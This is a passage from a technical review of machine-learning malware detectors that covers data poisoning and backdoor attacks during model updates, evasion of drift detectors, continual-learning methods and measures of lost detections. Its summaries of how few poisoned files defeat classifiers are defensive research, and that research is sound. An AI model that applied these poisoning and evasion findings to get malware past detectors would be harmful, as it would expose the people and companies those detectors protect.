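After a clean update, MalConv missed only 4 percent of the test malware. An attacker who knew everything about the model could greatly increase that share by poisoning very few files, which the researchers put at 32 in 32,000. An attacker without the model's internal parameters needed far more poisoned files, and only 32 percent of the malware got through. Keeping a model secret therefore helps, though that success rate would still be useful to an attacker with many copies to send.

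The attacker who controlled the labels could also avoid an obvious loss of accuracy. In a more cautious version of that attack, MalConv missed 79 percent of malware that contained the trigger but detected ordinary malware slightly better than before the update.

### Attacking a classifier and a drift detector together

Many companies would not rely on a classifier alone. Yang and colleagues, whose evasion tests appear in the previous section, also studied poisoning when CADE or Transcendent is used alongside the classifier. The original training set from BODMAS, a Windows collection, contained 4,741 malicious and 17,565 benign files. The set from AndroZoo, an Android collection, contained 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign files. As in the evasion tests, the attacker could train substitute models on 10 percent of these files.

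The company retrained the classifier and the drift detector from scratch on the original data plus the new files that the existing detector ranked as most unusual. Analysts labeled every new file correctly. In the experiment, all the added files were poisoned benign files. The attack again succeeded if malware got past both the classifier and the drift detector. In the Android test month, analysts usually inspected 500 of 4,103 apps.

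In this design, the poisoned files entered the training set because they were unusual. A company that uses drift detectors to choose unusual files for training may make it easier for an attacker to get poisoned files into an update.

The researchers used the same feature changes for the trigger as for evasion, so the results show how much the poisoning added. The figures below are for the classifier without a drift detector, with triggers made using a substitute classifier. The company added 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android apps.

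| Change to the malware | Missed without poisoning | Missed after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, up to 0.25 of a feature's range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, up to the full range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With large changes, evasion alone worked almost every time. Poisoning did not always help. For small changes to Windows malware made with one of the substitute autoencoders, the share the detector missed fell from 78.5 to 73.7 percent when poisoning was added.

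In the evasion tests, changing more features could make an attack on CADE less successful, because CADE's autoencoder placed files with unfamiliar combinations of feature values far from the centre of the benign class. On Android, the success rate fell when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50 from a pool of 200. It could rise again when the attacker changed 200 features from a pool of 1,000, because the larger pool contained more useful features.

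Large changes could still succeed against Transcendent, which measures distance from the boundary between the classes. Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal features instead of an autoencoder's, because the classifier's training is not designed to push benign files and malware far apart.

Adding more poisoned files could also make the attack less successful against CADE, and against Transcendent when it used an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder must rebuild each file from its compressed form, so it has to give different files different positions, and there is limited room near the benign centre. As poisoned files accumulate, the autoencoder learns to place files with the trigger further from that centre. This includes malware with the trigger, which the detector is then more likely to select.

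The measurements support this explanation in some settings. In an autoencoder that compressed each Windows file to eight numbers, the average distance between malware with the trigger and the benign centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In a larger autoencoder that used 128 numbers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android data, however, the distance grew in the larger autoencoder as well.

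A company cannot rely on this effect for protection, because an attacker can choose a moderate change and poison only a few files. Like the evasion tests, these experiments altered lists of features rather than working files.

### Evidence from image classifiers

A backdoor is less worrying if the next update removes it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) tested whether backdoors survive updates in image classifiers that learned new categories in stages. Ordinary backdoors planted in the first stage stopped working after two or three more stages, because later training changed the parameters they depended on.

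The researchers then designed two kinds of backdoor that lasted. In one, the attacker tampers with the training code. In the other, the attacker controls only one training stage, and all later stages are clean. This single-stage attack usually succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and its average success rate in the main image tests never fell below 82 percent. It worked about equally well against replay and against methods that restrict changes to important parameters. In one test on text, its average success rate was 93.4 percent.

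Guo and colleagues did not test malware, and their attacker had far more access than someone who uploads files to a scanning service. Their results are more relevant to a company that uses someone else's pre-trained model or training code. Updates to a malware detector also differ from these tests because each one contains new examples of the same two classes. That could weaken a backdoor, but clean updates might equally leave it intact, since they contain no malware with the trigger that would correct the model's mistake.

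*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies poisoned data that stops a model from learning something new. An anti-malware company hit by such an attack might update its classifier and find that it still could not recognise a new threat. The researchers ran 4,480 simulations in which a model learned ten categories one at a time. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

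In one attack, researchers gave all the images in one training stage the label of a category that the model had yet to learn. Accuracy on that category later fell by up to 62 percentage points on MNIST and up to 40 on CIFAR-10. Small changes to the new category's training images reduced accuracy on it to nearly zero in most cases. But when the researchers made small changes to the images in an earlier stage and left the new category's images clean, accuracy fell in some runs and rose in others.

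The strongest results required control over the labels or images of a whole training stage, or access to the category under attack. An outsider who contributes a few files to a monthly malware update has neither. The experiments are also closer to adding a new family to a classifier that sorts malware by family than to updating a model that labels files malicious or benign. They show that poisoned data can block learning in image classifiers, but not whether an attacker could do the same to a malware classifier.

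### Checks on incoming data

The simplest check is to wait and scan files again before training on them. A company can record the date of each label and hold back files whose number of flags is still changing. This removes some early labeling mistakes, but the model learns about new malware later. Some malware will also go undetected for longer than any practical waiting period.

Analysts can also inspect a random selection of files that the model confidently considers benign. This covers files that active learning and drift detection miss, but leaves less time for the files those methods select. If 1 percent of these files are malicious, a random check of 80 has a 55 percent chance of including at least one malicious file. The chance falls to 8 percent if only 0.1 percent are malicious. Small random checks can therefore reveal widespread labelling errors, but will usually miss poisoned files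 if there are only a few dozen. Even an analyst who inspects a poisoned file may correctly judge it harmless.

Software can look for labels that disagree with a file's features or with other sources. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of research on images, finds these checks most reliable against mislabelled files and weak against clean-label poisoning. Limiting how many files any one source contributes would make it harder to poison 3 or 9 percent of an update. The limit would do little against an attacker who needs only 32 files, and it would exclude some useful data.

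Stricter thresholds for pseudo-labels can cause detectors to miss more malware. When Alam and colleagues required malware labels to meet the same high threshold as benign ones, the share of malware missed over six months rose from 16.0 to 16.8 percent for decision trees and from 21.4 to 25.1 percent for a neural network.

Yudin and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 to distinguish files with a trigger from files that are merely new. They make many copies of a file's features, replace some important values with values from other files, and run the copies through the model. If *L*(*m*) is the model's average raw malware output after *m* replacements, they calculate

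change(m) = 100 × |L(m) − L(0)| / |L(0)|

Replacing values tends to damage the trigger, so the model's output should change most for a poisoned file. In a test on network traffic, 100 replacements changed the output by about 225 percent for poisoned samples, 150 percent for traffic from an unfamiliar application and 25 to 75 percent for familiar traffic. On Android malware, the output again changed most for poisoned files and second most for unfamiliar ones. CADE could not reliably distinguish poisoned files from unfamiliar ones.

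The Android test used 10,000 altered copies of each file at every noise level. With five levels, that would be 50,000 model runs per file, which might be practical for a few hundred suspicious files but not for a whole feed. The method also assumes that the model already has a backdoor. It may detect malware that uses the backdoor, but it may miss the first poisoned files to arrive because a clean model has no backdoor to disturb.

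Other backdoor checks have performed poorly on malware. D'Onghia and colleagues tried STRIP, which mixes a file with clean ones and looks for verdicts that stay unusually stable, but the results for clean and poisoned files overlapped too much. They also trained 400 copies of MalConv, half of them with backdoors, to teach another model to tell the two kinds apart. Despite the computation this required, that model did little better than guessing.

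A less resource-intensive measure, retraining the model on a small set of clean files, removed the backdoor when the paper's simple triggers were used. The paper does not report the same success against the more sophisticated triggers. A company that wants this option has to keep a set of files whose origin and labels it trusts, and have analysts replace them as malware changes.

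## Choosing an update method that keeps old knowledge

Once a company has chosen and checked the files for an update, it has to train on them without losing what the current model detects. Cumulative retraining on the full archive does this most reliably but takes the longest. The alternatives replace the archive with something smaller: a selection of stored files, artificial samples that resemble old files, a record of which parameters mattered, or the old model. In tests on malware, replay of stored files has come closest to cumulative retraining. Most methods that keep no old files have done little better than plain fine-tuning.

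### Replay of stored samples

Replay works in three steps:

1. After each update, the company keeps the features and labels of the files it trained on.
2. At the next update, it selects some of these old files. The number it selects is the replay budget.
3. It mixes them with the new files and trains the existing model on the mixture.

Each training step then measures the error on old and new files together. A change that helps the model detect this month's malware but makes it misclassify last year's raises the total error, so training tends to avoid it.

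The storage needed is modest if the company keeps only features. The 2018 version of the EMBER dataset describes each Windows file with 2,381 numbers, which take up about 9.5 kilobytes at four bytes each. Storing 20,000 files this way takes about 190 megabytes, and storing a billion takes about 9.5 terabytes. If the company changes its list of features, it will need the original files to extract the new features.

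The simplest way to choose old files is at random. A company can do this without an archive by storing a fixed number of files. Each new file may replace a random stored one, with a probability that falls as the total number of files seen grows. This keeps the stored set a random sample of everything the company has seen.

Other methods choose or use the stored files differently. iCaRL, designed for models that learn new classes over time, divides a fixed amount of storage equally among the classes and keeps the files closest to each class's average. A-GEM uses stored files to check each training step. If a step would increase the error on those files, A-GEM removes the part of the step that causes the increase.

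### Replay of generated samples

A company that cannot keep old files can train a second model, called a generator, to turn random numbers into lists of features that resemble those of the old files. At the next update, the old generator produces artificial samples, the old classifier labels them, and the company trains the new classifier on these samples and the new files. It also trains a new generator on the same mixture, so that the new generator can imitate files from both periods at later updates.

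The company has to store the generator and the classifier, but no files. However, each generator learns about older files only from the previous generator's output, so errors can build up. A generator may also produce combinations of features that no working program could have, and training on them teaches the classifier little about real malware.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits changes to the parameters, or weights, that matter most for old data. After training on the old data, the company estimates each weight's importance from how strongly small changes to it affect the model's predictions. During the next update, training minimises

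L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where L_new is the error on the new files, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ,old is its value before the update and Fᵢ is its importance. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the total if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore makes most of its changes to weights that mattered little before.

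EWC stores the old weights and one importance value for each, which together take up about twice the size of the model. The original version adds another penalty for every update, so its storage and computation keep growing. A later version, EWC Online, combines the importance values into a running total. Both versions calculate importance from the old data, so the company has to run that calculation before deleting the files.

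A related technique, gradient projection, removes from each training step the directions that matter most for old data. *SEED*, by Amalapuram and colleagues, combines it with a store of old samples. Removing both parts severely reduced detection of unseen malware on all the datasets tested. On two of them, BODMAS and APIGraph, projection contributed more than the stored samples.

### Distillation from the old model

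Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output. In Learning without Forgetting, a widely used version, the company first runs the old model on the new files and records its scores. It then trains the new model to match both the correct labels and the recorded scores:

total error = error against the labels + λ × difference from the old model's scores

The scores contain more information than the labels. Scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both mean malware, but the first shows that the file was hard for the old model to classify. The company needs to store only the old model.

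This method compares the two models only on new files. If nothing in this month's data resembles an old trojan, the new model can match every score recorded from the old model and still stop detecting the trojan. Some of the old model's scores are also wrong, and the new model may copy those mistakes.

Researchers often combine these techniques. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes Dark Experience Replay, which stores old samples with the old model's scores for them, so that distillation covers old data too. It also covers methods that add parameters for each task, but describes them as hard to use where a model must respond quickly.

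### The first broad test on malware

In 2022, Rahman and colleagues tested 11 continual learning methods on malware. Researchers had developed and evaluated most of these methods on images. The team used the 2018 EMBER data and 4,525 malicious Android apps from Drebin, an older collection. They ran each experiment ten times with the same type of neural network.

The table gives average accuracy over all updates, in percent. In the first column, the model classifies files as malicious or benign and is updated monthly. In the other two, it learns new malware families in groups.

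| Method | Windows, malicious or benign | 100 Windows families | 18 Android families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 93.2 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| Brain-Inspired Replay (generated samples) | 93.4 | 26.7 | 58.7 |
| Experience Replay (stored samples) | 75.9 | 28.0 | 55.2 |
| iCaRL (stored samples) | Not tested | 62.8 | 96.2 |
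| Cumulative retraining | 95.9 | 87.7 | 99.0 |

On the malicious-or-benign task, the best method closed only 0.3 points of the 2.8-point gap between fine-tuning and cumulative retraining. On Windows families, EWC finished 79 points below cumulative retraining and well below fine-tuning. Only iCaRL helped much on that task. It stores a fixed number of files, so each additional family leaves fewer for the rest, which may explain why it came closer to cumulative retraining on 18 families than on 100.

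Several methods did well in a third, easier scenario, in which the model is given the small group of families that a file belongs to. Experience Replay reached 94.0 percent on Windows files, compared with 97.1 percent for cumulative retraining. An antivirus company seldom knows a file's group in advance.

Replay can work well on the malicious-or-benign task, despite the low scores of Experience Replay and A-GEM. In the same paper, fine-tuning with a random 1 percent of the old files raised average accuracy from 93.0 to 93.9 percent, more than any of the 11 methods achieved. Replaying half the old files gave 95.4 percent and reduced training effort by 35 percent, while cumulative retraining reached 96.4 percent in this experiment. In the later *MADAR* experiments, Experience Replay's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 70.0 percent as its budget grew from 1,000 to 400,000 files, while that of simple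 random replay rose from 93.6 to 96.0 percent. Extra data of the same kind should not lower accuracy this much, so the cause is probably how the researchers adapted Experience Replay to this task.

Rahman and colleagues suggest several reasons why methods built for images did poorly. Much of the earlier research used MNIST, whose handwritten digits form fairly distinct groups of equal size, whereas malware families overlap and vary greatly in size. Only some combinations of malware features occur in a working program, and a generator or a weight penalty may not capture those constraints. Image researchers also often simulated drift by rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same way, which is very different from the gradual changes in real software. Rahman and colleagues did not test these reasons separately, so the explanations remain hypotheses.

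### MADAR and the variety within families

*MADAR*, a replay method introduced in 2025, is designed around the variety of malware. Rahman and colleagues found 2,899 labelled families in the 2018 Windows data, plus 11,433 malicious files without a clear family. The ten most common families changed from month to month. Emotet was in the top ten for 11 of the 12 months, but Fareit, the next most persistent family, was there for only eight.

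The larger families also varied internally. When the researchers plotted the files by their features, each large family split into scattered clusters, some closer to another family than to the rest of their own. iCaRL keeps the files nearest a family's average, so the files it keeps may represent one cluster and miss the others.

*MADAR* looks for less typical files with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data on randomly chosen features and cut-off values. A file unlike the rest of its family ends up alone after a few splits, while a file in a dense cluster takes many. The method averages each file's number of splits over all the trees and treats the most unusual tenth of each family as outliers.

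It then divides the replay budget in stages. For the Windows data, half goes to benign files, which it picks at random, and half to malware. Each family receives a share of the malware budget under one of two rules:

ratio: family's places = malware budget × family's files / all stored malware

uniform: family's places = malware budget / number of families

Half of a family's places go to outliers and half to more typical files. With a total budget of 10,000, a family that makes up 2 percent of stored malware gets 100 places under the ratio rule, 50 of them for outliers. If a family has fewer files than places, the method keeps them all.

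The next table compares *MADAR* with random replay, again by average accuracy in percent. For each type of task, it uses the rule that generally worked better, which was the ratio rule for the malicious-or-benign tasks and the uniform rule for families.

| Task | Replay budget | Fine-tuning | Random replay | *MADAR* | Cumulative retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, malicious or benign | 1,000 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
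| Windows, malicious or benign | 50,000 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Windows, malicious or benign | 200,000 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Android, malicious or benign | 1,000 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| Android, malicious or benign | 50,000 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| Windows families | 100 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 66.4 | 86.5 |
| Windows families | 1,000 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| Windows families | 20,000 | 26.5 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

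On Windows families, *MADAR* reached 85.8 percent with 20,000 stored files, compared with 66.8 percent for iCaRL, the best earlier method. On Android, it replayed 50,000 files and came within 0.4 points of cumulative retraining, which used 680,000. But random replay did just as well on Android with the same number of files and was only 1.2 points behind on Windows families, so most of the improvement comes from replaying real files. Careful selection matters most when there is room for only a few files per family.

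*MADAR* reduces training more than storage. After each update, it adds all the new files to its pool, and at the next update it selects old files from the whole pool. The budget limits how many old files the model trains on, but the company still keeps the whole pool. A second version searches for outliers in the network's internal output, which has 128 numbers per file instead of 2,381. It gives similar accuracy with less computation.

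Choosing outliers is also risky when labels are unreliable. A benign program mislabeled as malware would probably look unusual among real malware, so *MADAR* could select it again at every update. Analysts who have time to check only some of the replayed files should start with the outliers.

### Methods that keep no old files

Three recent methods are designed to protect old knowledge without storing past files. *MalCL* (Park, Ji and colleagues, 2025) improved generated replay for malware families. Its generator competes with a second network, which is trained to distinguish artificial samples from real ones. The generator is trained both to fool this network and to match the average internal features that the network computes for real malware. *MalCL* then keeps the artificial samples whose internal outputs in the classifier are closest to each family's average.

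*MalCL* averaged 54.5 percent on 100 Windows families, about twice the 26.8 and 27.0 percent of two earlier generated-replay methods. Cumulative retraining reached 88.7 percent. *MalCL*'s average rose to 74 percent when the researchers put the 50 largest families, which had about 5,400 files each compared with 670 for the rest, in the first training stage. A company cannot arrange for the largest families to appear first, so 54.5 percent is the better guide to performance in practice.

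Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, drop replay altogether and blend the old and new models. They fine-tune the old model on new files, then combine the two sets of weights one layer at a time:

blended weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × new weight

If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the blended weight is 0.56. Layers that changed a lot get a smaller λ and stay closer to the old model. Blending can work because the new model starts from the old one and usually stays similar enough to it. The researchers warn that blending may fail if the data changes sharply between updates, and that errors may accumulate over many updates.

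*FreeMOCA* averaged 66.3 percent on Windows families and 66.1 percent on Android families, compared with 54.5 and 59.0 percent for *MalCL*. Cumulative retraining reached 88.5 and 86.1 percent. On the malicious-or-benign task, the gains over fine-tuning were small. On Windows, the best variant raised accuracy from 92.1 to 93.6 percent, and the simplest form of blending raised it to 92.6 percent with the same λ.

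These family results can be roughly compared with *MADAR*'s, because all three papers add families in the same steps and use the same Windows and Android collections. The networks differ, so the fairest comparison is the gap between each method and cumulative retraining in the same paper. On Windows, the gap was 34 points for *MalCL*, 22 for *FreeMOCA* and less than one for *MADAR* with 20,000 files.

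Generated replay did not save memory either. Asadi and colleagues found that *MalCL* used an average of 284 megabytes per update, while storing the features of 20,000 real files takes 190 megabytes. *FreeMOCA* used a constant 16 megabytes. Generated replay therefore makes sense mainly for a company that is not allowed to keep old files, and blending was more accurate even in that case.

*RETROFIT* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studied the malicious-or-benign task instead. Its method freezes the old model and learns a restricted update from the new files. It then merges the update into the old model using a learned mask, which sets how much of each part of the update to keep. While learning the mask, it compares the old and new models on every training file. If the old model is confident in the correct label, the merged model learns to match it. If the old model is unsure and the new one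 is confident, the merged model learns from the new one. This avoids a flaw of ordinary distillation, which copies the old model even where that model is wrong.

He et al. used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and updated the model once a year. After the last update, they measured F1 scores (1 is perfect) on apps from the earlier years and from 2018.

| Method | F1 on 2014–2017 | F1 on 2018 |
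|---|---|---|
| No updates after 2014 | 0.759 | 0.425 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.942 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.656 | 0.919 |
| Best earlier method tested (ResAdapt) | 0.746 | 0.945 |
| *RETROFIT* | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Cumulative retraining | 0.943 | 0.938 |

The fine-tuned model did worse on old apps than a model that had never seen anything after 2014, even though it had trained on each of those years in turn. A company that tested only on recent apps would have seen a score of 0.942 and missed the decline. *RETROFIT* recovered about three quarters of the loss without reducing accuracy on new apps. It also helped in a test with 48 monthly updates and only 500 labels a month. The researchers did not compare it with replay, though they suggest combining the two where a company can keep some old data.

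### What average accuracy leaves out

High average accuracy on old data rules out widespread forgetting, but it is weaker evidence about security, partly because of how researchers calculate it. Most of the figures above average the results after every update, including early updates when the model had little to forget, but customers run only the latest model. *MalCL*'s average of 54.5 percent on Windows families includes a low of 21.8 percent, and *FreeMOCA*'s accuracy also declined as the number of families grew.

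Small differences in accuracy can hide larger differences in detection, because accuracy counts missed malware and false alarms alike. About one in ten apps in *MADAR*'s Android data is malicious, so the 0.4-point accuracy gap between *MADAR* and cumulative retraining could mean about 4 percentage points less malware caught if every additional error were a missed malicious app, or no loss of detection if every one were a false alarm.

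Methods that neglect small families can also score higher on average accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found the ratio rule better for malicious-or-benign classification because places given to many small families add little to overall coverage. Under that rule, a family with 10 files among 300,000 would get a sixth of one place in a malware budget of 5,000. An attacker who found that the model no longer detected such a family could use that family for a retrograde attack. Guaranteeing each family a minimum number of places would reduce this risk but lower average accuracy somewhat.

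Measures of forgetting have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how well the model learned in the first place. Asadi and colleagues compare accuracy on each old group of families with accuracy just after the model first learned that group. By this measure, a model that identifies 40 percent of a group at first and 40 percent a year later has forgotten nothing, even though it is a poor classifier. *FreeMOCA* lost only 0.6 points on Windows, yet its average accuracy was 22 points below that of cumulative retraining. Most of the shortfall probably comes from families the model never learned well.

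Averages also miss security regression, which, as Ghiani and colleagues point out, can occur even when a continual learning method reduces forgetting.

### Comparing the methods

The table below covers only malicious-or-benign classification. The last column shows how much of the gap between fine-tuning and cumulative retraining each method closed in its own experiment. The results are average accuracy on Windows files, except for *RETROFIT*'s, which are F1 scores on old Android apps. The times for *MalCL* and *FreeMOCA* are for one pass through the training data in the family task.

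| Method | Kept between updates | Training time | Fine-tuning → method → cumulative retraining | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay, 20% of old files | Archive or random sample | Half of cumulative retraining | 93.0 → 95.0 → 96.4 | 59% |
| *MADAR*, 50,000 files | Archive | Grows with the budget | 93.1 → 95.4 → 96.4 | 70% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old weights and their importance | Slightly more than fine-tuning | 93.1 → 92.8 → 95.9 | None |
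| Learning without Forgetting | Old model | Slightly more than fine-tuning | 93.1 → 93.2 → 95.9 | 4% |
| *MalCL* | Classifier, generator and artificial samples | 3,804 seconds | 92.1 → 93.2 → 96.5 | 25% |
| *FreeMOCA*, best variant | Old model | 49 seconds | 92.1 → 93.6 → 96.5 | 34% |
| *RETROFIT* | Old model | 15% more per pass than fine-tuning | 0.656 → 0.877 → 0.943 | 77% |

*RETROFIT*'s 77 percent does not show that it is better than replay, because the score covers only old apps and comes from a test with yearly updates, where fine-tuning lost far more than in the monthly Windows tests. All the results in the table also use files from 2018 or earlier. A company could make a more current comparison with *EMBER2024*, whose files Joyce and colleagues collected between September 2023 and December 2024.

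For a company that can keep old files, random replay with as many of them as it can store and train on is a sensible starting point. If that is only a few thousand files, *MADAR*'s selection method is worth adding. Replay also works with models built from decision trees, such as LightGBM, whereas EWC, *FreeMOCA* and *RETROFIT* adjust the weights of a neural network and cannot be applied directly to trees. If contracts or privacy rules forbid keeping old files, *RETROFIT* has the most encouraging results so far, but the company would still need some old malware, or a partner who holds it, to check what the updated model can no longer detect.

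## Finding malware that the new model no longer detects

Testers have to compare the old and new models' verdicts on old malware file by file, because the overall detection rate may not fall if the new model also detects files that the old one missed.

### Counting gains and losses

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of test samples that are negative flips. The positive flip rate (PFR) covers changes in the other direction. For *N* test samples:

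NFR = (samples right before the update and wrong after it) / N

PFR = (samples wrong before the update and right after it) / N

Each negative flip lowers accuracy by 1/N and each positive flip raises it by the same amount, so

new accuracy = old accuracy − NFR + PFR

Researchers usually measure forgetting as the best accuracy that any earlier model reached on a set of old data, minus the new model's accuracy on it. If the previous model was the best so far, Ghiani and colleagues show that this reduces to

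forgetting = old accuracy − new accuracy = NFR − PFR

If an earlier model did better than the previous one, forgetting also includes the gap between the two. An update that stops detecting 10 percent of samples and detects no new ones has the same forgetting, 10 points, as an update that stops detecting 30 percent and starts detecting another 20 percent.

An update can improve detection and still let old malware through. Suppose a company tests the previous model and the updated one on 10,000 old malicious files.

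| | New model detects | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model detected | 8,060 | 340 | 8,400 |
| Old model missed | 500 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 8,560 | 1,440 | 10,000 |

The new model misses 340 files that the old one detected, even though detection rises from 84.0 to 85.6 percent and forgetting is negative (3.4 − 5.0 = −1.6 points).

Those 340 files are 3.4 percent of all the malware tested, but 4.0 percent of the malware the old model detected. Published rates are generally shares of all the malware tested. Ghiani and colleagues describe their results as shares of "previously detected" malware, but their formula also divides by all the malware tested. Dividing such a rate by the old model's detection rate gives the share of earlier detections that the update lost. This correction matters most for weak models, because they detected less malware before the update.

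Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, which compares the flips with the number expected if the two models made their mistakes independently:

relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

In the example, this is 0.034 / (0.84 × 0.144), or 28 percent. The relative rate helps when comparing models of different accuracy, but a company that wants to know how much malware an update would let through needs the plain count.

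### Flips without any new data

Some flips occur even without drift or missing old data. Yan and colleagues compared two large image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but on 10.4 percent of the test images, one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause a negative flip rate of about 5.2 percent with no change in accuracy.

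Starting training from the old model's weights did not prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues found a higher negative flip rate on the images used for training than on the test images. So a company cannot assume that an updated model still detects a malicious file just because the file was in its training data.

### Lost malware in Android tests

Ghiani and colleagues measured lost detections on two collections of Android apps. ELSA has 7,500 malicious and 67,500 benign apps from 2017 to 2019. TESSERACT has 26,387 malicious apps and many more benign ones from 2014 to 2018. The researchers counted an ELSA app as malware if at least ten VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and a TESSERACT app if at least four did. They discarded apps with fewer flags.

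The researchers updated the models every three months, using 80 percent of each period's apps for training and the rest for testing. After each update, they compared the new model with the previous one on a backward test, which covered the current period and all earlier ones, and a forward test, which covered the current period and all later ones. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

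The main model was a small neural network that used binary features such as permissions and API calls. The researchers compared fine-tuning and cumulative retraining with five continual learning methods, including synaptic intelligence, which, like elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to important weights. The table gives average results, in percent, for malware in the backward test.

| Method | ELSA: detected | ELSA: lost per update | TESSERACT: detected | TESSERACT: lost per update |
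|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.0 | 3.17 | 84.9 | 2.92 |
| Replay of 200 apps | 83.2 | 2.76 | 85.7 | 2.28 |
| A-GEM | 83.5 | 3.46 | 85.1 | 2.83 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 83.9 | 3.38 | 84.9 | 2.93 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 83.9 | 3.40 | 85.0 | 2.92 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 84.5 | 1.48 | 84.6 | 1.87 |
| Cumulative retraining | 87.1 | 1.16 | 92.3 | 0.54 |

Models trained with A-GEM or either of the two weight penalties stopped detecting about as much malware as models trained with plain fine-tuning. Their slightly higher rates on ELSA are weak evidence of a difference, because the standard deviations were about 1.5 points. The distillation method, Learning without Forgetting, did much better. We can't infer much from the replay result about larger stores of old files, because a random 200 apps from ELSA would include only about 20 malicious ones.

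A combined rate for malware and benign apps would have hidden most of the problem. With fine-tuning on ELSA, an average update caused new false alarms on 0.48 percent of benign apps. A typical test period had about 125 malicious and 1,125 benign apps, so an update would stop detecting about four malicious apps and add about five false alarms. The combined negative flip rate would be 0.75 percent, compared with 3.17 percent for malware alone.

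Other models lost more detections. A linear model updated with synaptic intelligence stopped detecting 6.44 percent of ELSA malware per update when it used APIGraph features, which capture relationships between API calls. For a larger neural network that reads an app's sequence of instructions, the figure was 7.08 percent with fine-tuning and 2.91 percent with cumulative retraining.

Averages also hide bad updates. In an earlier workshop paper, *Understanding Regression in Continual Learning for Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues tested each ELSA update on malware from the period just before it. Fine-tuning lost 5.04 percent on average but 15.8 percent in the worst update, which would be roughly 20 apps in a test period with about 125 malicious ones.

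In the later paper's forward test, fine-tuning made the model stop detecting 3.08 percent of malware per update on ELSA and 2.09 percent on TESSERACT. The TESSERACT figure is lower partly because the model detected less of the malware there, only 70.8 percent.

The researchers also tested a family classifier on AZ-Class, a collection of Android malware from 100 families, adding ten families at a time. Synaptic intelligence with replay had a negative flip rate of 9.76 percent, compared with 1.52 percent for cumulative retraining. In these flips, the updated model assigns malware to the wrong family, so a product might still block the files. The samples in AZ-Class are not ordered by time, so the experiment does not reproduce how families appear in practice.

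These tests used unmodified apps, which signatures would often catch, so the rates measure only how often the model on its own stops detecting a known file. They do not cover modified copies or files that the model still detects, but by a smaller margin.

### Training the new model to keep correct verdicts

Positive-congruent training adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's output, with extra weight on samples that the old model classified correctly. Yan and colleagues developed it for images, and Ghiani and colleagues adapted it to malware. Training minimises

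total error = error against the labels + λ × Σᵢ [α + β × cᵢ] × ½ ‖f_new(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖²

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the old model classified sample *i* correctly and 0 if it did not. The last term is the squared distance between the two models' outputs, and λ controls the strength of the whole penalty.

The weight α applies to every training sample, and β is added for samples the old model classified correctly. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method is ordinary distillation. The malware tests used α = 1 and β = 0.5, so samples the old model classified correctly had a weight of 1.5 and the rest had a weight of 1.

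Setting α to 0, which ignores the old model's mistakes, worked poorly on images. The negative flip rate was 6.44 percent without the penalty, 5.25 percent with α = 0 and β = 1, and 3.90 percent with ordinary distillation. It fell to 2.35 percent with α = 1 and β = 5. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the samples to reproduce its correct answers. With β = 20, the rate rose to 6.94 percent and overall errors increased.

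On Android malware, raising either weight reduced lost detections, but raising α also lowered the F1 score. The next table shows the effect of adding the penalty, again in percent and for the backward test.

| Method | ELSA: detected | ELSA: lost per update | TESSERACT: detected | TESSERACT: lost per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.0 | 3.17 | 84.9 | 2.92 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 83.7 | 1.05 | 81.3 | 1.75 |
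| Synaptic intelligence with the penalty | 83.1 | 1.19 | 81.2 | 1.75 |
| Learning without Forgetting with replay, no penalty | 83.5 | 1.29 | 84.9 | 1.51 |

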